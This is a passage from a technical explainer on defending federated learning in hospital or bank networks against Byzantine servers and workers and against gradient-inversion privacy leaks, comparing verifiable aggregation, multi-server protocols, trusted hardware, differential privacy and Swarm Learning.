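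The check itself adds little computing time or traffic. With 20 workers and 100,000 parameters, it took about 0.13 seconds of the 2.1 seconds that each worker spent computing, and added 1.56 kB to roughly 605 kB of traffic. The computing time grows with the model, but the extra traffic does not. If the times grew in proportion, the check would take about 23 seconds for ResNet-50, and adding and removing the masks would take another six to seven minutes. These figures come from a single-threaded prototype, so a faster implementation could reduce them.

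### Proving that the server followed a robust rule

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) have the server prove which workers' models it excluded and how it combined the rest. The server can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that numbers satisfy a stated relation without revealing the numbers.

Each worker scales its model to length 1 and commits to every entry $w$ by publishing

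$$c = wG + oH$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve and $o$ is a secret random number. The commitment hides $w$, and the worker cannot later open it as a different value. Commitments can also be added, so anyone can compute a commitment to the sum of the workers' entries without knowing the entries.

The workers publish their commitments, including one to each model's original length, on a bulletin board from which nobody can delete anything. They send the models and the secret numbers to the server. The server adds up the scaled models and computes the cosine of the angle between this sum and each scaled model. It excludes every model whose cosine is below a threshold, restores the others to their original lengths and averages them. It also proves that it carried out the cosine calculations, the exclusions and the averaging correctly, and anyone can check these proofs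 against the bulletin board.

The server therefore cannot change a model, exclude one that passed the filter or return a different average. It also cannot ignore a branch whose signed commitment reached the board before the deadline, because the proofs must include every such commitment. This closes the gap in EIFL for those branches, but an honest branch could miss the deadline in an asynchronous network.

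Lesaignoux and colleagues chose the cosine filter because it is easy to prove that the server applied it correctly. Comparisons require a lot of computation in a zero-knowledge proof, and the filter needs only a few per worker, while a median requires sorting the values of every parameter.

Scaling the models before adding them fixes a weakness in LearningChain's filter, where one very long gradient could control the sum. But because the server restores the original lengths before averaging, a Byzantine branch could send a model that points in nearly the right direction but is 1,000 times too long. That model would pass the filter and dominate the average, so a valid proof would certify a useless result. The only limit on length that the protocol describes is the range of numbers its arithmetic can hold.

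The attacks in the experiments were subtler than this. Lesaignoux and colleagues used three datasets, six attacks and up to 40 per cent malicious workers. With the filter, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the median, 4.1 for Krum, and 1.8 for an earlier method of their own that is impractical to verify. On handwritten characters, the filter classified every worker correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, Min-sum, it misclassified about 19 per cent of the workers when 40 per cent were malicious, and the server's proofs would still be valid.

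The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and they filled hundreds of megabytes. Time and storage both grow in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of workers. For ResNet-50, the commitments alone would take up about 680 MB per branch, compared with 90 MB for the model.

The total delay therefore depends heavily on how often the workers need a proof. At five minutes each, proofs for 1,400 gradient steps would take almost five days, while proofs for 30 rounds of federated learning would take two and a half hours. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that such delays may be acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting and preparing the data takes much longer.

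### Servers that check each other

Several servers can check each other's intermediate results instead of producing one large proof. In *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), each worker splits its update among two or more servers, encrypts the parts and publishes a commitment to every entry. The servers compute on the encrypted parts and can decrypt a result only if they all cooperate.

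For Krum, each server computes the squared differences between the workers' updates. Before decrypting these differences, the servers multiply them by a secret random number, which hides their values but preserves their order. A second server checks every difference against the workers' commitments. If any check fails, the honest server withholds its share of the decryption and the round ends without a new model.

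One honest server is enough to catch a wrong calculation, however many servers there are. The system tolerates Byzantine workers to the same extent as the chosen aggregation rule, which can be Krum or the trimmed mean. In tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 40 per cent of workers malicious, accuracy fell only slightly from about 90 per cent.

Krum needs a lot of traffic because it compares every pair of workers. With two servers and 100,000 parameters, it used 110 MB for ten workers and 26 GB for 200. The ten workers' updates would total about 4 MB unencrypted. For ResNet-50, ten workers would need roughly 26 GB if traffic grew in proportion to the model's size. The trimmed mean used 61 MB for ten workers. Kasyap and colleagues report much lower overhead for simpler rules.

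### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each branch verifies the signature and checks that the hash matches the program the group agreed on. The branch then encrypts its gradient so that only the protected program can read it.

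The program can run MDA or any other aggregation rule without the restrictions that zero-knowledge proofs impose, so it resists Byzantine workers as well as the rule it runs. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR, which combines robust aggregation with trusted hardware, but give no figures for its overhead.

The branches must trust the manufacturer and the security of its processor. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors, and an intruder with such a key could pass off a false program as the agreed one. The machine's owner still controls its power and network connection, so they can hold back a branch's gradient or switch the machine off.

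| Scheme | Catches a wrong aggregate | Catches a branch being left out | Tolerates Byzantine workers | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbunov and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, fewer than half | shared training data |
| *EIFL* | yes | not if the server claims it dropped out | no | every worker following the protocol |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | yes | yes, if its commitment arrives in time | yes, within the filter's limits | the bulletin board |
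| Kasyap and colleagues | yes | yes, from the published commitments | yes, within the chosen rule's limits | one honest server |
| Trusted hardware | prevents it | no | depends on the rule | the processor and its manufacturer |

### What happens after a failed check

When a check fails, the branches know that the result is wrong, but they do not have the right one. They can keep their last good model and try again. If the same server cheats in every round, training stops, just as if the server had crashed. By contrast, ByzSGD continues with one Byzantine server copy out of five, and no one has to identify that copy.

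Decryption in PRoVeFL needs every server. Adding a server makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but also adds a machine that can end every round by not taking part. The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues avoids this problem because the remaining machines take over the work of any machine they ban.

The hospital group could keep a spare server and repeat a failed round there. If the check reliably identified the server as the cause of the failure, two servers would be enough to tolerate one Byzantine server, whereas ByzSGD needs five. The Byzantine server could waste one round before the group stopped using it.

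A silent server is harder to handle because in an asynchronous network it might only be slow. With the scheme of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the branches could ask both servers and accept the first result with a valid proof, because the bulletin board fixes the inputs, so each round has only one correct result. However, a Byzantine branch could publish its commitments but send its model only to the Byzantine server, leaving the honest one unable to produce a proof. The bulletin board must also keep working. If several machines maintain it by consensus, they need to number at least four to tolerate one Byzantine machine, which cancels much of the saving.

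## Keeping training data confidential

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a hospital or bank with sensitive data, but ByzSGD protects only the model's integrity, not the data's confidentiality.

Replicating the server makes confidentiality harder to keep. With five copies of the server, each branch sends its gradient to five machines instead of one, and each of them can read it. Encrypted connections keep outsiders from reading the gradients, but the copies must decrypt them to run MDA.

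Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of capturing any given machine, independently of the others. With five copies of the server, ByzSGD can withstand the capture of only one. The chance of capturing two or more is 2.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single server. But an intruder needs only one copy to read every branch's gradients, and the chance of capturing at least one rises from 5 to 23 per cent. The serverless designs have the same problem, because every branch receives the others' gradients or models.

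### How a gradient reveals the data behind it

In the simplest case, anyone who sees the gradient can recover the data from it. For a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias, the gradient for each weight is its input times a shared factor, and the gradient for the bias is that factor. If a scan has three pixels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the factor is 0.4, the branch sends 0.08, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.4. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives the pixels.

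A real gradient averages over a mini-batch and comes from a network with many layers, so an attacker usually has to search for the data. This is gradient inversion. The attacker guesses an image $x$ and a label $y$, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the one the branch sent for its real data $(x^*, y^*)$:

$$\arg\min_{x,y}\ d\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x,y),\ \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x^*,y^*)\bigr)$$

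Here $d$ measures the difference between two gradients. Many images can produce similar gradients, so attackers also use general knowledge about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains a stronger version, in which the attacker searches only among images that a pretrained generative model can produce. This model turns a short list of numbers into an image, so the attacker has far fewer numbers to find. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks now extend to large batches, information collected over several rounds, and text.

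Researchers disagree about how well this works on a hospital's data. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, treat the reconstruction of patients' images as a real threat and test a defence on several types of medical image. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They judge reconstruction "improbable" in up-to-date configurations, even when the mini-batch holds a single image and the attacker knows the correct labels. Only one detector became vulnerable, and only when workers trained it in a mode meant for making predictions. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software.

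Valadi and colleagues' result depends on the server following the protocol, which a Byzantine server need not do. It also depends on the attacker having no learned knowledge of what the data look like. But chest X-rays resemble each other much more than holiday photographs do, and large public collections of them exist, so an attacker could train a model to generate them. Valadi and colleagues mention an earlier attack on medical images that relied heavily on the images' typical structure.

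They leave open whether their conclusions hold for other kinds of data, such as bank transactions or patient records. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning on such records to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the specific risks.

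### What the median of models prevents

A Byzantine server can read gradients and also choose the model at which a branch computes them. If it chooses suitable weights, a unit responds to only one scan in the mini-batch, and the server can recover that scan from the unit's gradient by division, as in the example with three pixels. Valadi and colleagues describe attacks of this type that insert a wide layer into the network.

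Asynchronous ByzSGD offers some protection because the median that each branch takes keeps every parameter within the range of the honest copies. If those copies are close together, one Byzantine copy can do little to introduce special weights. It also cannot add a layer if the branches' own software fixes the structure of the network.

The synchronous version protects training data less because a branch fetches a single model and checks it with two filters. A gradient computed at a rejected model never leaves the branch. But when exchanges are rare, the outlier filter is loose enough that a crafted model might pass.

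The median does not protect training data from an attacker who only reads the gradients. To recover training data by matching a gradient, the attacker needs to know the model used to compute it. With five server copies and a quorum of four, that model is one of only five possible medians. An intruder who controls one server copy and one branch has received all five models and can try each median.

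Momentum does not hide the gradients either. If a branch sends the running average $m_t$ in place of its latest gradient, anyone who has kept the previous message can calculate

$$g_t = \frac{m_t - \beta\, m_{t-1}}{1-\beta}$$

Some networks also keep a running average of statistics about their inputs. Valadi and colleagues apply the same algebra to this average to recover the exact statistics of a worker's latest mini-batch. Larger mini-batches do help protect the scans, because each gradient mixes more of them. They also make MDA's noise condition easier to satisfy.

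### Why robust rules conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a common way to hide individual gradients. Each pair of branches agrees on a random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. Suppose three branches have gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The first two share the number 5, the first and third share −3, and the last two share 7. They send 2.8, 3.0 and −2.8. None of these reveals a gradient, but their sum is 3.0, the correct total. In practice, each pair uses a separate random number for each parameter.

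Robust rules need the individual gradients, which the masks hide. If five branches hold 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and two Byzantine ones each hold −41, the server learns only that the total is −77. It cannot compute distances between gradients or sort them, so it cannot run MDA, Krum or the median. A compromise is to reveal the sums of small groups and compare those, but with only seven branches this has the same weakness as bucketing.

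Waiting for a quorum also stops some masks from cancelling. A server copy in asynchronous ByzSGD uses the first five gradients to arrive, so its sum still contains the masks that these five branches share with the other two. The branches can send extra information to remove those masks, but then different copies may compute sums over different groups. If copy A sums branches 1 to 5 and copy B sums branches 2 to 6, the difference between the totals is the gradient of branch 1 minus that of branch 6. Both totals are visible in the models that the copies send out, so an intruder who controls branch 6 can work out branch 1's gradient.

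### Splitting each gradient between two servers

The way around this conflict is to let servers compare gradients that neither can read. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, do this with two servers, a model server and a second one that selects which gradients to use:

1. Each branch splits its gradient into two random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 37.4 and −36.4 for a gradient of 1.0. It sends one part to each server.
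2. For every pair of branches, the servers jointly compute the squared distance between the two gradients. Only the selecting server learns the result.
3. The selecting server runs the robust rule on these distances and obtains a weight for each branch.
4. It splits the weights into parts as well. The servers jointly compute the weighted sum of the gradients, which only the model server learns. It then updates the model and makes it public.

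Adding numbers in this split form is easy, because each server adds its own parts. Multiplying them takes a trick called a Beaver triple. The servers hold parts of three numbers prepared in advance, $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are random. To multiply $x$ and $y$, they reveal to each other only $x-a$ and $y-b$, and use

$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

With $x = 3$, $y = 4$, $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the servers obtain $x - a = -2$ and $y - b = 2$, and the formula gives 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12. The random numbers $a$ and $b$ hide $x$ and $y$, so neither server may hold a complete triple.

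The result is the same as running the same rule on one ordinary server. Any rule that needs only distances works, including Krum and MDA. MDA qualifies because it compares diameters and then weights the chosen gradients equally. The coordinate-wise median does not work because it has to sort the values of every parameter.

The selecting server learns all 21 distances between the seven branches' gradients. From these it could tell that the children's hospital is unusual, but not in what way. He et al. consider this a minor leak for large networks, because the same distance can come from a small difference in every parameter or a large difference in one.

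Each branch sends two vectors per step instead of one. For ResNet-50, this is 180 MB, compared with 449 MB for five server copies. The servers have more to do, because they exchange two masked vectors for each pair of branches, a total of about 3.8 GB in each direction per step. He and colleagues tested the protocol on one laptop, with five workers, Krum and a network of 1.2 million parameters. After adjusting the times for realistic connections, they found a moderate overhead.

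Their privacy proof allows the parts to be ordinary decimal numbers, but adding a random number from a limited range does not hide a value completely. If the random number lies between −100 and 100 and a server receives 100.9, the server can tell that the value is at least 0.9. Secret sharing normally avoids this by using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

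The protocol needs the servers to follow its steps and keep their parts from each other. He et al. allow the servers to be curious, meaning they may study everything they receive. The paper is less clear about servers that work with malicious branches. It allows this in one place but elsewhere makes a key assumption that the servers have no incentive to do it.

A Byzantine server can easily break the protocol. The model server can publish any model. The selecting server can give one branch a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the published update is that branch's gradient. The model server would not detect this, since it receives only its own part of each weight. The selecting server could therefore obtain each branch's gradient in turn without the model server's help.

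### What the second server learns in DP2Guard

DP2Guard, the two-server system of Han and colleagues, uses the same kind of splitting but avoids joint multiplication. Each server subtracts the average of its own parts from each of those parts. The primary server then sends its results to the secondary server, which adds them to its own. The random masks cancel, leaving each worker's gradient minus the average gradient, $g_i - \bar g$.

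The secondary server gives each worker two scores. One measures how much the worker's centred gradient contributes to the main direction of variation, and the other measures how closely its direction matches that of the other workers' gradients. A clustering step divides the workers into two groups by these scores. If the groups are clearly separate, the system treats the smaller one as malicious. Each worker also has a trust score that carries over from round to round and determines its weight $\tau_i$ in the aggregate. The weights sum to 1.

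In tests with 50 workers, 40 per cent of them malicious, DP2Guard reached 64.5 to 66.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the workers' data differed. Plain averaging fell to 10 per cent under the worst of the four attacks.

Han and colleagues also state a theorem that neither server alone learns anything about the gradients. Their own equations contradict it. The system publishes the aggregate $G = \sum_i \tau_i g_i$, and the secondary server knows the weights and every centred gradient, so it can calculate the average:

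$$\bar g = G - \sum_i \tau_i\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

Adding $\bar g$ to each centred gradient then gives every worker's true gradient. Suppose three workers hold 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The secondary server sees −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, and the published aggregate is 1.0. The weighted sum of the centred values is −0.1, so the average is 1.0 − (−0.1) = 1.1 and the first gradient is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. This calculation comes from checking the equations, not from a published criticism.

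Han and colleagues ran a gradient inversion attack that recovered only noise from DP2Guard. The same attack recovered recognisable images from unprotected gradients, which the secondary server can compute. This flaw looks repairable, because both scores depend only on inner products of the centred gradients, which can be calculated from the distances between workers' gradients. The secondary server could obtain those distances with the protocol of He and colleagues, but this would require the joint multiplication that DP2Guard was designed to avoid.

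### Differential privacy

Hiding the gradients still leaves the trained model, which can itself reveal something about the data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model tries to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak by adding random noise. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

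$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, replacing one patient's scan changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

To achieve this, a branch first shortens the gradient of any scan that is longer than a limit $C$. Replacing one scan in a mini-batch of $b$ can then move the average by at most $2C/b$. The branch adds normally distributed noise to every parameter, for which a standard choice of standard deviation is

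$$\sigma = \frac{2C}{b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Every parameter gets the same amount of noise, so the noise vector's length grows as $\sigma\sqrt d$ with the number of parameters $d$, while the gradient's length is at most $C$. This makes MDA's noise condition harder to meet. With seven branches, two of them Byzantine, the condition requires the typical error to stay below 1.25 times the gradient's length. The table uses $C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for a single step, and assumes a true gradient of the maximum length, 1.

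| Model | Parameters | Length of the noise with a batch of 128 | Batch needed for MDA's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for tabular records | 50 | 1.1 | 110 |
| CifarNet | 1.76 million | 201 | 20,500 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 735 | 75,200 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out sampling error and because the gradient shrinks during training. Privacy loss also adds up, so a branch would need about 37 times as much noise to give the same guarantee for 1,400 steps as for one, though drawing each mini-batch at random removes part of this increase. A bank training a small scoring model might be able to tolerate that much noise, but a hospital group training an image network would not.

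Researchers conjectured in 2021 that combining differential privacy with robustness is impractical for this reason. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* that the conjecture relied on a criterion that is sufficient for robustness but stricter than necessary. The table therefore shows where ByzSGD's proof stops applying, but it doesn't show that training must fail there.

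### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah and colleagues work out what any method must lose. They consider $n$ workers with $m$ records each, up to $f$ of them Byzantine, and a server that follows the protocol but is curious. Apart from logarithmic factors, the training error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{m^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f}{m^2\varepsilon^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

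The $d$ term is the error due to privacy alone. The $G^2$ term is the error due to robustness alone, where $G$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ. The middle term is the additional error from having both. If every branch doubles its number of records, the two terms with $\varepsilon$ fall to a quarter, but the $G^2$ term, which comes from differences between patients, stays the same.

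With a suitable aggregation rule, the middle term is only $f/d$ times as large as the error due to privacy, so it hardly matters for a large neural network. But for the coordinate-wise median, the known upper bound on the error has an extra factor of $d$ in that term, which makes the term twice the error due to privacy when there are two Byzantine branches.

Their own rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), avoids this factor. Like MDA, it searches all subsets of $n-f$ vectors, but it picks the one whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Privacy noise points in a different direction at each branch, so it adds less to this measure than to the total variance. Searching every subset is feasible for seven branches but not for large groups with many faults.

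### Noise that cancels between branches

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) later reduced the accuracy lost to privacy protection. Each pair of workers shares a secret random seed and uses it to generate noise that one adds and the other subtracts, as in secure aggregation. But this noise is limited in size, so the server can still compare the noisy gradients. Each worker also adds some noise of its own. The algorithm, CafCor, applies momentum and then a robust rule that repeatedly reduces the weight of the vectors contributing most to the direction of greatest variance.

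The noise cancels fully only in a plain sum of all the workers' messages. A Byzantine worker can leave its half out, and it can also tell the server its seeds, so that the server subtracts the noise they produced. The noise that two honest workers share remains secret. For comparison, the paper gives these orders of error, where the guarantee covers a branch's whole dataset and not just one record:

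| Arrangement | Order of the error | Relative size with seven branches, two of them Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server adds the noise | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| CafCor | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 3 |
| Each worker adds independent noise | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 7 |

In experiments with 100 workers, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 72 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers did equally well. When each worker added noise independently, accuracy stayed below about 30 per cent. When all the malicious workers gave their seeds to the server, CafCor's accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 per cent.

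However, the privacy in these runs was weak. The values of $\varepsilon$ were between 26.4 and 39.6, and even the lowest allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 290 billion. The guarantee covers a whole dataset, which is harder to protect than one record, but a bound this loose guarantees a hospital almost no privacy. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how accurate CafCor would be with strong privacy.

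CafCor also works poorly with a quorum. If a server copy used only five of the seven messages, the noise those five branches shared with the other two would remain in the result.

### When the servers may be Byzantine

Allouah and colleagues call the server untrusted, but they assume that it follows the protocol and is only curious about the training data. Both He and colleagues and Han and colleagues assume the same of their two servers. None of these three systems keeps the model correct if the server that updates it is hostile.

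The hospital group could combine ByzSGD with independent noise at each branch. The privacy guarantee would then hold whatever the server copies did, even if an intruder used them to send a crafted model, because the branch shortens its gradients and adds the noise before sending anything. Each branch would have to send the same noisy gradient to all five copies. If it added fresh noise for each copy, an intruder who collected all five versions could average them and more than halve the noise. For an image network, however, the noise would violate the condition on which ByzSGD's proof depends, as the table of batch sizes shows.

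Cryptography can protect both properties with less damage to accuracy. Allouah and colleagues mention a 2023 scheme by Gu and colleagues that combines zero-knowledge proofs with secure aggregation to handle malicious workers and an untrusted server. They criticise its heavy computation and the failure to measure the loss of accuracy. Trusted hardware can also protect both properties, within the limits described earlier.

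Among the designs with several servers, Kasyap and colleagues' PRoVeFL comes closest to confidentiality without a trusted server, because it needs only one honest server to protect both the updates and the result. It still reveals the scaled differences between updates to the servers. It also generates heavy traffic with Krum and, unlike ByzSGD, stops training whenever one server refuses to take part.

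## How well the methods fit a hospital group or a bank

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every machine can verify who sent a message, which is easy to arrange in a hospital group or a bank. The head office knows all its sites, so it can give each machine a certificate and have the others ignore messages that lack one.

Three other features of such organisations fit the methods less well. There are few branches, they serve different patients or customers, and one head office probably administers every server.

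### A branch with unusual patients

The guarantees weaken as the branches' gradients differ more, but a single branch can fare worse than the general bounds would imply. Suppose all seven branches are honest. Six treat adults and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while the seventh, a children's hospital, sends −1. A server copy in asynchronous ByzSGD waits for five gradients and averages the three closest together. At least four of the five come from adult hospitals, so the children's gradient is never among the three. The children's hospital could therefore compute gradients throughout training without affecting the model it later uses on children.

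In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested the median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules in more than 54,000 training runs on three real medical datasets: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin images from six centres. The rules gave the least influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was a Swiss hospital with only 30 training patients. In the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to lose influence, so a hospital with plenty of data can still be ignored.

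Malkani did not test MDA, and he assumed an honest server. But MDA also selects gradients by distance, so it probably has the same weakness. The hospital group should therefore record how often MDA discards each branch's gradients. It should also measure the model's accuracy separately on each branch's patients, because an average over all patients could hide a failure at the children's hospital.

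### Few hospitals of very different sizes

The medical collaborations in the collection Malkani used have between two and six members. At that size, asynchronous ByzSGD can tolerate at most one Byzantine worker. With four hospitals and one possible attacker, Krum's guarantee does not apply, and the trimmed mean equals the median because both average the middle two values.

Centres can also hold very different amounts of data. In the skin dataset, the largest centre holds 53.4 per cent of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9 per cent. If both have an equal vote, each image at the smallest centre counts about 28 times as much as one at the largest.

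Weighting the votes by the number of images causes a worse problem. A weighted median is the value at which the weights on either side balance, so if one centre has more than half the weight, the result is always that centre's value, whatever the other five centres send. When the largest centre attacked, the attack itself reduced the accuracy of the rules that depended on these weights by 16 to 25 percentage points.

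Malkani repeated the training without the attacking hospital to separate this damage from the loss of that hospital's honest data, which a robust rule cannot replace even if it limits the attack's effect. With rules that give every hospital one vote, losing the largest skin centre's data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, and the attack lowered it by another 2.3 to 3.8. In the heart data, leaving out the hospital's patients lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points, while the attack changed it by no more than 2.6.

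### Honest mistakes

A branch can send harmful gradients without being under attack. MBZUAI's article *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) gives the example of badly trained doctors who label data incorrectly. Robust rules can help because they depend only on what a branch sends. If one branch swaps the labels for "benign" and "suspicious", its gradients will usually stand out.

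A branch with wrong labels may stand out in the same way as a children's hospital with unusual patients. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so a person has to check. Doctors from another branch could relabel a sample of the scans, if the law allows them to see it. If the original labels are right, the group needs a model that suits those patients, and excluding the branch would be a mistake.

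Robust rules don't protect against a mistake that most branches share. Suppose all seven branches export their labels with the same software, and an update makes it record some cancers as benign. The branches' gradients will be similar, so MDA will include them in its average.

Independently labelled data could reveal the error. The Bant defence applies this idea by scoring workers on a trial dataset. MBZUAI reports that on heart recordings, with 60 per cent of the workers sending gradients from flipped labels, Bant achieved a score of 0.956 out of 1, while a standard training method achieved 0.262. But if the trial data came only from adults, Bant could also give the children's hospital a low score.

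### When one cause compromises every server

The earlier figure of 2.3 per cent for losing two or more of the five server copies, compared with 5 per cent for a single server, assumed that an intruder captures each machine independently:

$$1 - 0.95^5 - 5(0.05)(0.95)^4 \approx 0.023$$

But if head office administers all five copies, a stolen administrator's password or a malicious software update could compromise every copy at once. Suppose there is an additional 3 per cent chance of such an event. The total becomes

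$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.023 \approx 0.052$$

or 5.2 per cent, slightly more than the original 5 per cent for one server. Replication has then gained nothing, provided that the single server would not have faced the same danger. This could be true of a tool that the group bought only to manage the five copies.

A stolen head-office password would threaten a single server too, so the comparison has to include that risk on both sides. The table does this in two ways. The third column adds the risk from this shared cause to the 5 per cent. The last column keeps each server's total risk at 5 per cent, of which the shared cause accounts for 3 percentage points.

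| Servers | Independent causes only | Shared cause added | Shared cause included in the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.0% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Five copies, one may be Byzantine | 2.3% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Eight copies, two may be Byzantine | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Adding copies lowers the risk in both columns, but no number of copies can bring it below 3 per cent. Going from five copies to eight cuts the independent risk by almost three quarters, but when the shared cause is part of the 5 per cent, the total falls only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. The group would do better to spend its money on reducing the shared risk.

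These probabilities are invented for illustration, and a real group would find its own hard to estimate. They don't cover the branches. If the same password opens the seven branch machines, the intruder also controls all the workers, and no arrangement of servers can protect the model.

### What separate trust domains would require

A trust domain is a set of machines that one administrator, supplier or intruder could control together. Five server copies in five buildings are still in one trust domain if the same account can log in to all of them. To get close to the 2.3 per cent, the hospital group would have to separate the copies in several ways.

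Each copy needs its own administrators, who cannot change the other copies. It also needs its own login system and encryption keys, because an intruder who controls a shared login system can create an administrator account on every copy. If all five copies run in one company's cloud, a failure or breach at that company could affect them all. The group might run one copy at head office, two at branches with their own technical staff, one at a partner university and one with a cloud provider.

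Software is harder to separate. Few groups could afford to have five teams write five versions of ByzSGD, so a mistake in the code would affect every copy. They can at least update one copy at a time and compare its models with the others' before updating the next. But ByzSGD can withstand only one faulty copy, so if the update makes that copy faulty, the group is not protected against an intruder who captures another during the test.

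Separate servers also do not help if one person can change their instructions. Whoever starts the training chooses the network, the learning rate and the number of faults to allow for. The branches could require several administrators to sign these settings before accepting them.

The finished model also needs protection. If head office installs one server's model in every clinic, an intruder at head office can replace that model after five servers have trained it correctly. Each clinic can prevent this by downloading the final models from the servers itself and taking their median, as it did during training.

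### One organisation or several

This much separation would be odd in a single organisation, because head office normally appoints the administrators, buys the software and decides which model the branches use. It can also take back any independence it grants. Replicated servers may protect the organisation from a broken machine or an intruder who takes over one server, but they do little to protect the branches from head office.

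A single organisation also has simpler options. It could put one well-guarded server under two administrators who must approve each other's changes, keep old versions of the model, and test each new version on scans that the server never sees. If the law allows, it could even collect the scans in one place, and then it would not need distributed learning.

Hospitals or banks that are independent of each other have more reason to distrust the server. Whoever runs it could favour their own patients, study a competitor's updates or leave them out. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a technical and legal primer, notes that competitors may refuse to join a project that concentrates power in one organisation. Independent members can also protect themselves better, because each can run a copy of the server with its own staff and systems.

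So the methods fit a group of independent organisations better than they fit the branches of a single organisation, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose as their example. Their example works best for a large bank or hospital group whose branches already run their own systems, perhaps because they were once separate companies, but the branches would have to keep that independence.

Two problems remain even when the hospitals are independent. Patients may differ even more between separate hospitals than between branches, and there are often too few hospitals to outvote more than one bad member.

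### Swarm Learning among hospitals

Swarm Learning is the best-known attempt to remove the central server from medical training. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) tested it on more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays. Only authorised members can join. They train on their own data and use a blockchain to elect a leader that merges their parameters before the next round. The jointly trained models outperformed those trained at individual sites.

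Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, some of whom work for Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), ran their experiments on two HPE servers rather than across separate hospitals. They divided the data among between 3 and 32 simulated members and merged the members' parameters using ordinary or weighted averages. The software also offered the median, which would have limited the effect of a bad member but not of a bad leader.

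The article describes the blockchain as providing "robust measures against dishonest participants", but reports no experiment with a dishonest member. A blockchain can control who joins, but it does not show that the leader merged the parameters correctly. Changing the leader does not remove this danger. If the seven hospital branches chose a leader at random each round, there would be a 97 per cent chance that one of the two Byzantine branches would lead at least one of the first ten rounds.

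*Swarm Learning* (2024), a survey, describes this weakness and a defence proposed by Rongxuan and colleagues. Each member continually assesses the risk from every other member, including the leader, by checking how far that member's parameters have moved and how much accuracy has changed. The survey reports that experiments supported the defence. Those experiments tested an addition to Swarm Learning, so they do not show that the 2021 system can survive a hostile leader.

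Later projects moved closer to real use. In *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on breast scans at hospitals in Zurich and Cambridge and on public data from Duke University in the United States. The researchers kept the Duke data on their own system. The joint model did better than the local models on scans from Germany and Greece.

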